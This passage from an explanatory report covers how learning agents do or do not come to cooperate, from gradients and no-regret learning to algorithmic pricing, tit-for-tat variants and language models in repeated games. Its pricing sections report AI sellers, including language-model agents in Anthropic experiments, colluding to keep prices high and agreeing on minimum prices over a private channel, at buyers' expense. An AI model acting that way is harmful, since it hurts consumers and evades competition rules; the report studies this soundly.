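Many learning methods estimate the slope of this payoff, called the gradient, and adjust the policy in the direction that raises the payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the slope with respect to p is −1 for every q, so p falls to 0 from any starting point. In the stag hunt, the slope was 4q − 3, so hunters who started out trusting enough learned to hunt the stag.

The two agents' total payoff is 2 + p + q, which rises with p because the partner's payoff includes 2p. The first agent's gradient leaves that term out. If both agents start at 0.5, each earns 1.5. If each then lowers its probability by 0.1, each gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.2 from the other's, so both end up with 1.4. After four more such steps they earn 1 each, even though each agent's change at every step improved its own payoff given what the other was doing at the time.

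Some learners reach defection more slowly than others. A neural network usually produces p indirectly, for example as 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and learns the number θ. The slope with respect to θ is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about −0.01 when p is 0.99. An agent that almost always cooperates at the start will therefore be slow to unlearn cooperation, and a short training run could make its cooperation look stable.

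### What no-regret learning guarantees

An agent's regret is how much more the best single action would have earned against the other agents' actual moves than the agent did earn. Some learning methods, called no-regret methods, are mathematically guaranteed to shrink the average regret per round to zero whatever the other agents do, even if they keep changing.

If every agent learns this way, their average play, meaning the share of rounds they spend on each combination of actions, approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Average play is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent would have earned more by playing one fixed action throughout, with the others' moves unchanged. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do many other patterns, and the agents may keep cycling among them.

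In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such pattern is mutual defection. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in every round, so an agent's average regret is the share of rounds in which it cooperated. No-regret learners must therefore almost entirely stop cooperating, even with a partner that copies their previous move. An agent that always cooperates with this partner earns 2 per round, but its regret is calculated as if the partner would have made the same moves anyway, in which case defecting would have earned 3. The agent can eliminate its regret by defecting, but then both earn 1.

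The guarantee is less restrictive in the game with the options Grab, Apart and Join. In one coarse correlated equilibrium, one agent grabs and the other stays apart in every round, earning 3 and 2 respectively. In another, both agents join in half the rounds and alternate between Grab/Apart and Apart/Grab in the rest. Each then averages 3.75, the same as it would have earned by always grabbing. Both agents earn more in the second equilibrium, but the guarantee allows either. It only ensures that each agent averages at least 2 in the long run, because staying apart always earns that much.

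A stronger guarantee, no swap regret, can even rule out the better pattern. Swap regret also counts what an agent would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. An agent would have earned 6 instead of 5 in half the rounds if it had grabbed instead of joining, so learners with no swap regret would stop joining.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Outside matrix games, agents have to combine small movements to cooperate or defect, and one may be harder to learn than the other. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied this with two grid-world games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Each agent learned independently with its own deep Q-network.

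In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each. Apples reappear some time after an agent takes them. An agent can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hitting someone earns no direct reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples reappeared and how long a player stayed out, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and counted how often they fired. Agents fired more when apples were scarce or when players who had been hit stayed out for a long time, and they mostly ignored each other when apples were plentiful.

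To find out what kind of dilemma this was, the researchers treated agents trained where apples were plentiful as cooperators and those trained where apples were scarce as defectors. They had the agents play each other in every combination and put the average rewards in a two-by-two table. When the rewards met the conditions for a social dilemma, they usually formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. Against an aggressive opponent, an agent got more reward by being aggressive than by being peaceful, because two aggressive agents took turns removing each other and each had some time alone with the apples.

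In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are that close. The wolves hunted together more often when the group bonus or the reward distance was larger. Some met up before hunting, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Depending on the settings, the same procedure produced a Prisoner's Dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken, which has the same structure as the hawk-dove game.

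Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but led to more joint hunting in Wolfpack. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) noted in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* that the effect in Gathering held at every level of scarcity. Their explanation is that larger networks could learn whichever behaviour required more coordination. An agent can collect apples without paying much attention to the other player, but it has to track that player to hit it. A lone wolf only has to follow the prey, while a pack hunter must also track its partner.

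Greater patience led to more defection in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because firing brings a reward only later, when the other player is gone. But in the Markov game by Barfuss and colleagues, patience led to cooperation because defection later caused a collapse that hurt everyone. Whether patience promotes cooperation therefore depends on which behaviour has the better delayed consequences.

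The peaceful agents in Gathering are "cooperators" only in the sense that they leave each other alone. In this report's terms, they are closer to agents that avoid conflict. They all do better than if they attacked each other, but they don't have to work together to do so. Wolfpack is the better test of whether agents learn to do something they can only do together.

### The same question with newer methods

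The 2017 comparison covered two small network sizes and a learning method that many researchers have since replaced. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common replacement, adjusts a policy directly and limits how much the policy changes at each update. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents in nine worlds, once with individual rewards and once with a reward shared by all agents.

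Guo and colleagues also compared how well cooperators and defectors did as the number of cooperating partners changed. The last column gives the main incentive to defect, which is fear if defectors do better when others defect, and greed if they do better when enough others cooperate.

| World | Return with own reward | Return with common reward | Main incentive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 164 | Fear |
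| Harvest: Open | 67 | 420 | Fear |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 338 | Fear |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 342 | Fear |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 398 | Fear |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 505 | Fear |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 | Greed |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 | Greed |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 227 | Greed |

Selfish learners did worse in all nine worlds, so the general finding holds with a newer method. The experiment compared rewards and did not test the effect of network size. The nine worlds do not include Gathering or Wolfpack. Coop Mining is the closest to Wolfpack, since agents can mine iron alone or work together to mine more valuable gold.

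The last column shows that not all of these failures can be explained by a constant incentive to defect. Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, strictly defines a social dilemma as one in which a cooperator always gains by switching to defection, whatever the rest of the group does. Under that definition, the gradient favours defection everywhere, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But in the six worlds with fear, an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. Selfish learners still failed to reach mutual cooperation, much as the hunters settled for hares. In Harvest: Open, a single defector could do severe damage by taking the last apple in a patch, after which nothing grew back.

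This comparison used cooperators trained with a common reward and defectors trained with individual rewards. A defector trained specifically to exploit cooperators might have revealed a temptation to defect that these defectors did not.

### Pricing algorithms

Both the gradient and the regret calculation hold the partner's behaviour fixed. If agents remember earlier rounds, an action now can change what the partner does next, and even a selfish learner may discover this. Pricing software is the main apparent example. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), the idea that independent pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices above the competitive level emerged around 2015.

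The usual model is Bertrand competition, in which firms set prices and buyers then choose among them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning programs play it repeatedly. In their basic version, two firms sell similar but not identical products, and each unit costs 1 to make. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the share of buyers that firm 1 attracts is

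e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator stands for buying from neither firm. A firm's profit is its price minus 1, multiplied by its share. The Nash equilibrium price for a single round is about 1.47, and the price that maximises the firms' combined profit is about 1.93. The table below compares 1.47 with 1.78, a price the programs often settled on.

| | Rival charges 1.78 | Rival charges 1.47 |
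|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.78** | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.16, 0.33 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 0.33, 0.16 | 0.22, 0.22 |

For the sellers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a high price counts as cooperation.

Each program could choose among 15 prices and received both firms' prices from the previous round as input. It therefore kept an estimate for each of 15 prices in each of 225 situations, or 3,375 estimates. It used a discount factor of 0.95. The probability that it chose a price at random after t rounds was e^(−βt), so its choices were random at first and became less so over time. A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions.

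Their measure, the profit gain Δ, works like normalised welfare but covers only the sellers:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The gain is 0 at the single-round equilibrium and 1 if the firms price like a monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. It was 85% in the combination the researchers examined most closely, and fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Experiments with people have often found collusion between two sellers but rarely among more, although some recent ones found levels comparable to the programs'.

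### How the programs punish price cuts

The programs may have charged high prices only because they hadn't learned that a lower price would earn more, so high prices alone don't show that they learned to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues tested for this by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round after learning had ended. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13% in the next round, to roughly 1.54. The prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average, and such cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

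After a small cut, both programs went below the price that the researchers had imposed, whereas a system drifting back to its resting point would have raised its prices. The program that had been forced to cut lowered its price further as soon as it regained control, which makes sense if it had learned that a cut leads to a price war.

Two other tests support the same explanation. When the programs could not remember previous prices, and so could not punish anyone, they earned little more than the competitive profit. The gain also fell when they gave less weight to the future, to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. About 12 of those 16 percentage points could come from rounding the equilibrium price up to the nearest available price.

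So these independent learners did not overcome the gradient in the single-round game. Each treated its rival as part of the environment, but the rival responded to a price cut by lowering its own prices. In about half of the sessions, each program's policy was an exact best response to the other's, and programs that fell short of a best response typically lost very little. Selfish learning led to cooperation because the programs had also learned to punish price cuts, a mechanism with a long history in game theory ("Reciprocity in repeated games").

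### Training time, exploration and the choice of algorithm

Learning this way is very slow. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tested, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take about eight years at one price change every five minutes. The researchers reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their software in simulations, where a whole session takes seconds.

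Training in a simulation helps only if the learned behaviour carries over to new rivals. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the programs had learned about coordinating applied only to their original partners. The programs recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but to a somewhat lower profit gain. A firm that deployed a trained program would therefore still need to let it learn in the real market, though for less time.

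The result may also depend on how the programs explore. In the main experiment, β was 4 × 10⁻⁶, so a program still chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds and 2% of the time after a million. Both firms followed the same schedule and eventually stopped experimenting. Real firms have no reason to match their schedules, and a firm in a changing market may never stop exploring. The original experiment partly answers this objection because it produced the result across a wide range of settings, but it tested only one kind of algorithm with declining exploration. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, cite later work showing that the results depend on exploration, parameter settings, market structure and whether the algorithms are alike.

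The choice of Q-learning seems to matter most. Calvano and colleagues chose it because it is popular and has few settings to tune, though they admitted that little is known about the software firms use. Bichler and colleagues tested seven other methods, including PPO, in every possible pairing. The firms sold identical products, and the firm with the lower price got all the buyers. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB had reached competitive prices. PPO also moved towards the competitive price when the products differed. The identical products are unlikely to explain the contrast with Calvano and colleagues' experiment, because their Q-learning programs still had a profit gain of over 77% when the products were perfect substitutes.

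Competitive prices also took a long time to emerge when both methods learned only from their own profits, with a median of 600,000 rounds. Methods that used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds. The objection about training time therefore also applies to the reassuring finding that prices became competitive. A market could spend years before prices settle, and neither experiment's final prices describe that period.

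The type of regret guarantee matters here too. Bichler and colleagues point to a proof that learners with no swap regret end up earning almost nothing above cost in this market. But ordinary no-regret learning allows coarse correlated equilibria with high prices.

The clearest exception was UCB, which picks the option with the highest estimated payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty. Two copies kept prices near the maximum, possibly because identical learners tend to make the same move at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two deterministic copies would only compare mutual cooperation, worth 2, with mutual defection, worth 1. They would settle on cooperation without any threat of punishment, but a partner that behaved differently would disrupt this cooperation. In the pricing experiment, UCB's prices were much lower against PPO, though still above the competitive level.

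Calvano and colleagues raise a similar concern about earlier work by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than farsighted programs with memory. The shortsighted programs couldn't have sustained high prices through punishment, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy. High prices can come from punishment, accidental synchronisation or poor learning, but only punishment gives a seller a good reason not to cut its price.

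### Language models as sellers

Language models have presumably read about price wars, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn about them. Fish and colleagues asked whether pricing agents built on these models would reach high prices without instructions to collude. They found that the agents could keep prices high when the products differed and each agent set a new price every round after seeing the recent history, including its rivals' prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Fish and colleagues claim to be the first to study this experimentally.

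Bichler and colleagues found that this also worked with identical products, where most of the standard methods had come to price competitively. But the result depended on how they connected the model to the market. In an arrangement that used the model less often, it saw a summary of past results and gave a probability for each possible price every 25 rounds. A program then drew prices from this distribution until the next update. Two such agents moved towards competitive prices. When a high price failed, they shifted probability to lower ones, much as an ordinary learning algorithm might.

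In one mixed market, an agent that posted a price every round kept its price high, and its rival learned to price just below it and take the buyers. The first agent sometimes cut its price to win sales, then returned to the maximum. Both prices could stay above cost in this cycle, but neither settled, and the sellers did not benefit equally at every stage.

This sensitivity makes outcomes in real markets hard to predict. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) criticises earlier studies for usually assuming identical or nearly identical agents. In its model, differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain, because the less patient seller has more to gain from a quick price cut. Bichler and colleagues' results for mixed markets suggest that differences between agents do not always have this effect.

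In experiments from August 2026, Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a Bertrand pricing game. All bought at the same wholesale price of 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk over a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In round 1, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

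Anthropic reports that removing the private messages did not stop the agents, which watched a public listings board and matched each other's prices to the penny. Matching alone is weak evidence, since sellers of identical goods also charge the same price under perfect competition. The strength of the evidence depends on how far the price was above 10, and Anthropic gives no prices or profits for this game. The messages in the other version are clearer evidence because they show the agents agreeing to avoid competition.

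The agents' similarity may have made matching easier, but similarity does not reliably help. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### Whose payoffs count

The high prices in these experiments benefit both sellers. If both of Calvano and colleagues' firms charge 1.78 instead of 1.47, each firm's profit rises from 0.22 to 0.32, for a combined gain of about 0.20. Buyers lose more than the sellers gain. Their benefit, which economists measure in this model as a quarter of the natural logarithm of the demand formula's denominator, falls from about 0.72 to 0.44, a loss of 0.28. Some of the loss is money that moves from buyers to sellers. The rest arises because 17% of buyers now buy from neither firm, compared with 6% before.

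The high price is therefore not a joint gain once buyers are included, and it also lowers the total payoff. A price cut, which is defection from the sellers' point of view, benefits the buyers. A profit gain of 87% is a success for the two firms but close to the worst case for their buyers. Anyone who claims that agents have learned to cooperate has to specify whose payoffs count.

The effect of cooperation on outsiders is easy to overlook in games that seem harmless. In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects cooperate by staying silent, and the payoff table leaves out everyone who would benefit from a conviction. The payoffs in Wolfpack also leave out the prey.

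Third parties can lose even when the agents never make an agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with lasting memory divided several markets among themselves without exchanging messages. It also reports work by Affonso in which online platforms and their sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of language-model shopping agents. The platforms' and sellers' strategies reinforced each other at the consumers' expense.

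Competition law is poorly suited to such cases because it mostly targets explicit agreements. An investigator could read the messages that agents left in Anthropic's private channel, but Q-learning programs leave no such record. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could instead obtain the software and test it in a simulated market, which is impossible with human managers. Bichler and colleagues' results imply that the test would have to reproduce the whole set-up, including the information the model receives and how often it sets a price, because the same model can compete in one set-up and keep prices high in another.

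## Reciprocity in repeated games

If two players are likely to meet again, each can make its later behaviour depend on what the other does now, so cooperating can benefit even a selfish player. Game theorists worked this out decades before the Q-learning programs that punished price cuts found it by trial and error.

### When another round makes cooperation pay

Suppose that after each round, another follows with probability δ, called the continuation probability. An interaction then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and an agent that earns x per round can expect x/(1 − δ) in total.

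In the game with the options Grab, Apart and Join, joining gives both agents 5, but either can get 6 by grabbing. Say that both agents join until one of them grabs, and that the other then grabs in every later round. The agent that broke the arrangement gets 6 once. From then on, the best it can do is stay apart, for 2. Joining is at least as good if

5/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 5 ≥ 6 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/4. An interaction with that continuation probability lasts only 1.33 rounds on average.

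The threat is believable because Grab/Apart is an equilibrium of the single round, although both agents would do better if they went back to joining. If the punishing agent withdrew to its own patch instead, the offender could keep grabbing and get 3 per round, and the threshold would rise to 1/3. No punishment can bring the threshold below 1/4, because an agent can always get 2 by staying apart.

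More generally, let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and P the payoff in each round of permanent punishment. Cooperation is then sustainable if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, this gives (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players must not know which round is the last. If they know that they will stop after ten rounds, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the tenth. Their behaviour in the ninth therefore can't affect the tenth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The three-action game avoids this problem because it has two unequal equilibria. The agents can plan to take turns grabbing in the last four rounds, which gives each of them 10. If one grabs too early, the other grabs in all four, and the offender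 gets 8, so it loses more than the 1 it gained by grabbing early.

### What the folk theorem allows

The folk theorem extends this reasoning to almost any outcome. It covers every combination of average payoffs that the players can produce together and that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. For each such combination, the repeated game has an equilibrium that produces it if δ is close enough to 1. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a well-known version in 1986, with an extra condition for three or more players.

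In the three-action game, each agent can hold the other to 2. If both join in every round, each gets 5, which is more than 2, so the theorem covers this outcome. It also covers a pattern in which both join in half the rounds and one grabs from the other in the rest, for averages of 5.5 and 2.5. The exploited agent goes along with this because refusing would leave it with 2. (Extortion strategies deliberately use such threats, as "Learning to shape how the other agent learns" explains.) Playing an equilibrium of the single round forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, whatever δ is, so Grab/Apart in every round remains possible, as does permanent defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that agents will reach it.

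Repetition makes the choice less bleak. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. With δ = 0.9, an interaction lasts ten rounds on average, and the expected totals in the Prisoner's Dilemma are as follows.

| | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20, 20 | 9, 12 |
| **Always defect** | 12, 9 | 10, 10 |

This is a stag hunt in which cooperating is fairly safe, because tit-for-tat is the better choice if the partner plays it with probability above 1/9.

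An ordinary learner has to learn separately what to do after each possible history, rather than choose between two finished strategies, and reciprocating benefits it only if its partner already reciprocates. Two learners that start out acting at random give each other no reason to cooperate, so both may learn to defect before either learns to respond. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that giving agents a memory makes cooperative equilibria possible but doesn't remove those in which both always defect. They found that even in a Prisoner's Dilemma where agents remember only one round, learning can favor permanent defection over cooperation.

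### After one mistake

Strategies that perform equally well when no one makes a mistake can perform very differently after a mistake. Grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last action after a good payoff (here 2 or 3) and changes it after a bad one (0 or 1). In the table, two copies of the same strategy play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the first player defects by mistake in round 2. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting.

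| Round | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (mistake) | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, D | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | D, D | C, D | C, C |
| 6 | D, D | D, C | C, C |
| Long-run average for each | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Suppose two players are cooperating and the first defects by mistake in round 2. If both use grim trigger, the second retaliates in round 3. The first, which has gone back to cooperating, then retaliates in turn, and neither ever cooperates again. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern. With win-stay lose-shift, the first player earned 3 from its mistake and defects again, while the second earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn only 1, so both switch back to cooperating in round 4.

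This quick recovery leaves win-stay lose-shift open to exploitation by a hostile partner. Against a player that always defects, it cooperates every other round and averages 0.5 per round, while the defector averages 2. The defector would also average 2 by cooperating, so defecting is slightly better if early rounds count for more. One round of punishment is therefore too little to deter defection in this version of the game, but two rounds would be enough if δ is above about 0.62.

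Tit-for-tat can also be made more forgiving. If it ignores a random third of its partner's defections, a cycle of retaliation ends after an average of two retaliations. A partner that always defects would then earn about 1.67 per round, still less than the 2 it could earn by cooperating.

### Reciprocity without labelled actions

An agent playing tit-for-tat must know which actions count as defections, but actions in Markov games are seldom labeled as cooperation or defection. An agent using Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), therefore judges its partner's action by how much the partner stands to gain from it.

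Before meeting a partner, an amTFT agent trains with a copy of itself in two ways. In one, each copy learns to maximise its own reward, which produces a defecting policy. In the other, both learn to maximise their total reward, which produces a cooperative policy. The agent begins a game with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner does something that this policy would not have done in its place, the agent estimates the gain:

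debit = partner's expected reward after its actual action − partner's expected reward after the cooperative action

The agent makes both estimates by simulating the rest of the game many times after each action, assuming that everyone cooperates from then on, and compares the averages. It keeps a running total of the debits, and when the total crosses a threshold, it switches to the defecting policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1. After the k steps, it resets the total to zero and returns to cooperation. The partner can act as it likes during the punishment, which makes amTFT resemble win-stay lose-shift more than ordinary tit-for-tat.

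Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, with exact values and no noise, even an all-knowing partner does best by cooperating if

value of lasting cooperation − value of lasting defection > d/δ

where d is the most it can gain from a single deviation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the left side is 1/(1 − δ) and d is 1, so δ has to exceed 1/2, the same as for permanent punishment.

They tested the method in Coins, a game on a 5 × 5 board. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. The next table compares amTFT with three alternatives. The "grim" agent defects permanently once its partner takes any action other than the one the grim agent considers cooperative.

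| Strategy | Reward with a copy of itself | Reward against a defector, relative to defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only amTFT made cooperation the better choice for its partner. Two agents can both cooperate without making the same movements, but the grim agent treats even a harmless detour as a defection, so it behaved almost exactly like a defector. Such a detour adds nothing to the debit in amTFT. The results were similar in a version of the video game Pong where the player who scored a point gained 1 and the opponent lost 2. In Coins, a new learner trained against a fixed amTFT agent learned to cooperate, while one trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it.

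An amTFT agent needs a simulator of the game in advance, including the partner's rewards, and must be able to observe the partner's actions. It also needs a punishment that the partner cannot exploit, and a threshold high enough to tolerate estimation errors but low enough to limit cheating. The most restrictive assumption is that all cooperative policies divide the reward in the same way and can be combined freely. In a bargaining problem such as Bach or Stravinsky, two amTFT agents with different ideas of a fair agreement could each record the other's proposal as a debit and punish it.

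### S# and cheap talk

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for a program that could cooperate with both people and other programs. They first compared 25 existing algorithms across two-player games with two actions each, in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. They ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff, worst-case performance and survival in an evolving population. An algorithm called S++ had an average rank of 1.2, compared with 15.3 for a generous form of tit-for-tat and 17.6 for win-stay lose-shift. The latter two did well in Prisoner's Dilemmas but not across the full range of games, particularly in long matches, because they didn't adapt enough to their partners.

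S++ first uses the description of the game to compute a set of "experts", which are strategies or learning methods. One expert might punish departures from a fair arrangement so that the partner learns to accept it, while another tries to get the larger share. The program also keeps an aspiration level, which is its estimate of the payoff it can achieve per round. It picks an expert that could meet this level, follows it for several rounds, and adjusts the level based on what it earned. When two copies played chicken, both first tried to bully each other, then switched to fair experts when that failed.

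S++ did not cooperate consistently with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds each, S++ and its human partner both cooperated in less than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

Crandall and colleagues therefore added cheap talk, meaning nonbinding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. The new version, S#, uses phrases from a fixed list to announce the plan of the expert it is following. When its partner proposes a plan, S# favors experts whose plans are compatible with it. In the last of three studies, 66 people played three repeated games through an interface that hid their partner's identity. Allowing messages doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a person.

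Without messages, S# is the same program as S++, and the improvement disappears. A later study, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, notes that the silent program cooperated far more with similar machines than with people. The study examines a resource-sharing game with two kinds of fair outcome, "aloof cooperation" and "efficient cooperation", which resemble staying apart and joining. Efficient cooperation offers more but is riskier. A promise to join could help a wary partner choose efficient cooperation, but S# can make such a promise only because its designers gave it strategies that are easy to put into words.

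### Language models and a single defection

Language models can talk and are trained on text about tit-for-tat, but they may still use reciprocity poorly. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games with each other and with simple scripted partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after that defection. The result held when the researchers changed the order and names of the options or expressed payoffs as dollars or coins.

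GPT-4's behaviour looks like grim trigger, but it could also be selfishness. The number of rounds was fixed, and defecting earns the most against a partner that will cooperate anyway. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected from the start. But when they told it that its partner sometimes makes mistakes, it began cooperating again in round 3. This information made the defection look like an accident without changing the payoffs.

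GPT-4 also had trouble taking turns. In a repeated game like Bach or Stravinsky, two players who alternate between the concerts each average a payoff of 2.5 per round without needing a coin toss. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a scripted partner that alternated. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

### The memory curse

Ten rounds are too few for agents to get stuck in a long cycle of retaliation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play four games with copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, and varied the number of past rounds the agents could see from 0 to 80. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise their long-term payoff and to reason before choosing, and told them that another round would follow with a probability of 99%.

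The four games included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the third game, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, with a bonus of 2 for the player who made it and a penalty of 2 for the other. The fourth was a trust game where mutual cooperation gives 10 each and mutual defection gives 4 each. According to the formula above, permanent punishment can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 1/4 in the Traveler's Dilemma, 1/2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, and 5/8 in the trust game. A continuation probability of 0.99 is far above these thresholds.

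The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for some of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Game and model | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 99 | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 73 | 75 | 23 | 4 |
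| Traveler's Dilemma, Mistral-7B | 18 | 12 | 25 | 22 | 17 |
| Trust game, Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 100 | 51 | 33 | 7 |
| Trust game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5 | 100 | 98 | 90 | 98 |

Showing the models a single past round often brought cooperation close to 100%, which fits the theory, since tit-for-tat depends only on the previous round. Longer histories then reduced cooperation in many cases. Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations as "cursed" and 10 as "immune", meaning that cooperation stayed at 95% or more. However, the immune classification excludes the shortest histories, and some cursed combinations had little cooperation to begin with, such as Mistral-7B in the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only two of the seven models became less cooperative as histories grew longer.

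The other five models cooperated in almost every round of that game once they could see any history, so they had almost no defections to respond to. An agent that always cooperates would have produced the same record. When Liu and colleagues removed the instruction to reason, all seven models cooperated in at least 87% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma even with no history. Without history, a model cannot reward or punish earlier moves, so this looks more like the default contributions in the collective-risk game than like reciprocity.

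### Why longer histories hurt

Liu and colleagues suggest that a stray defection provokes retaliation, and that models that can still see both are less willing to try cooperating again. Even with a short history, one player has to cooperate first to end the retaliation, because each new defection renews the record. In the trust game, a Gemma-3-12B agent that could see two rounds switched to cooperation in round 3 to break the pattern. With 80 rounds in view, the same model decided to keep mirroring its partner's defections. Its average payoff fell from 8.59 with two rounds of history to 5.19 with 80. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which too long a memory reduced cooperation among people.

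Their best evidence for this explanation comes from altering the history. In the trust game, they always showed the models 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest few with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, though less when more of the real history remained. The contents of the history must therefore matter, not just its length.

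The evidence about the models' reasoning is weaker. Liu and colleagues counted words in the reasoning texts and found that forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "forgive", were more common in immune combinations than in cursed ones (50% versus 34% of the relevant words at 80 rounds). But the opposing list includes "pattern" and "consistently", which a model may use more often because it has a longer record to describe.

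To test whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of such reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever happens. This would produce the same results when it plays against copies of itself. Pairing it with a partner that always defects would help distinguish the two explanations.

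Reasoning did not always reduce cooperation. With 80 rounds of history, reasoning first lowered Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate in the trust game from 100% to 7%, but it raised Gemma-3-12B's in the public goods game from 0% to 53%.

All seven models were openly available by 2025 and are much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the percentages may be a poor guide to current systems. A designer could still try telling agents that some defections are mistakes, which worked for GPT-4, or showing them a summary instead of the full record. The section "Contracts, mediators and reputation" covers how much repetition helps compared with contracts or mediators.

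### When copies defect together

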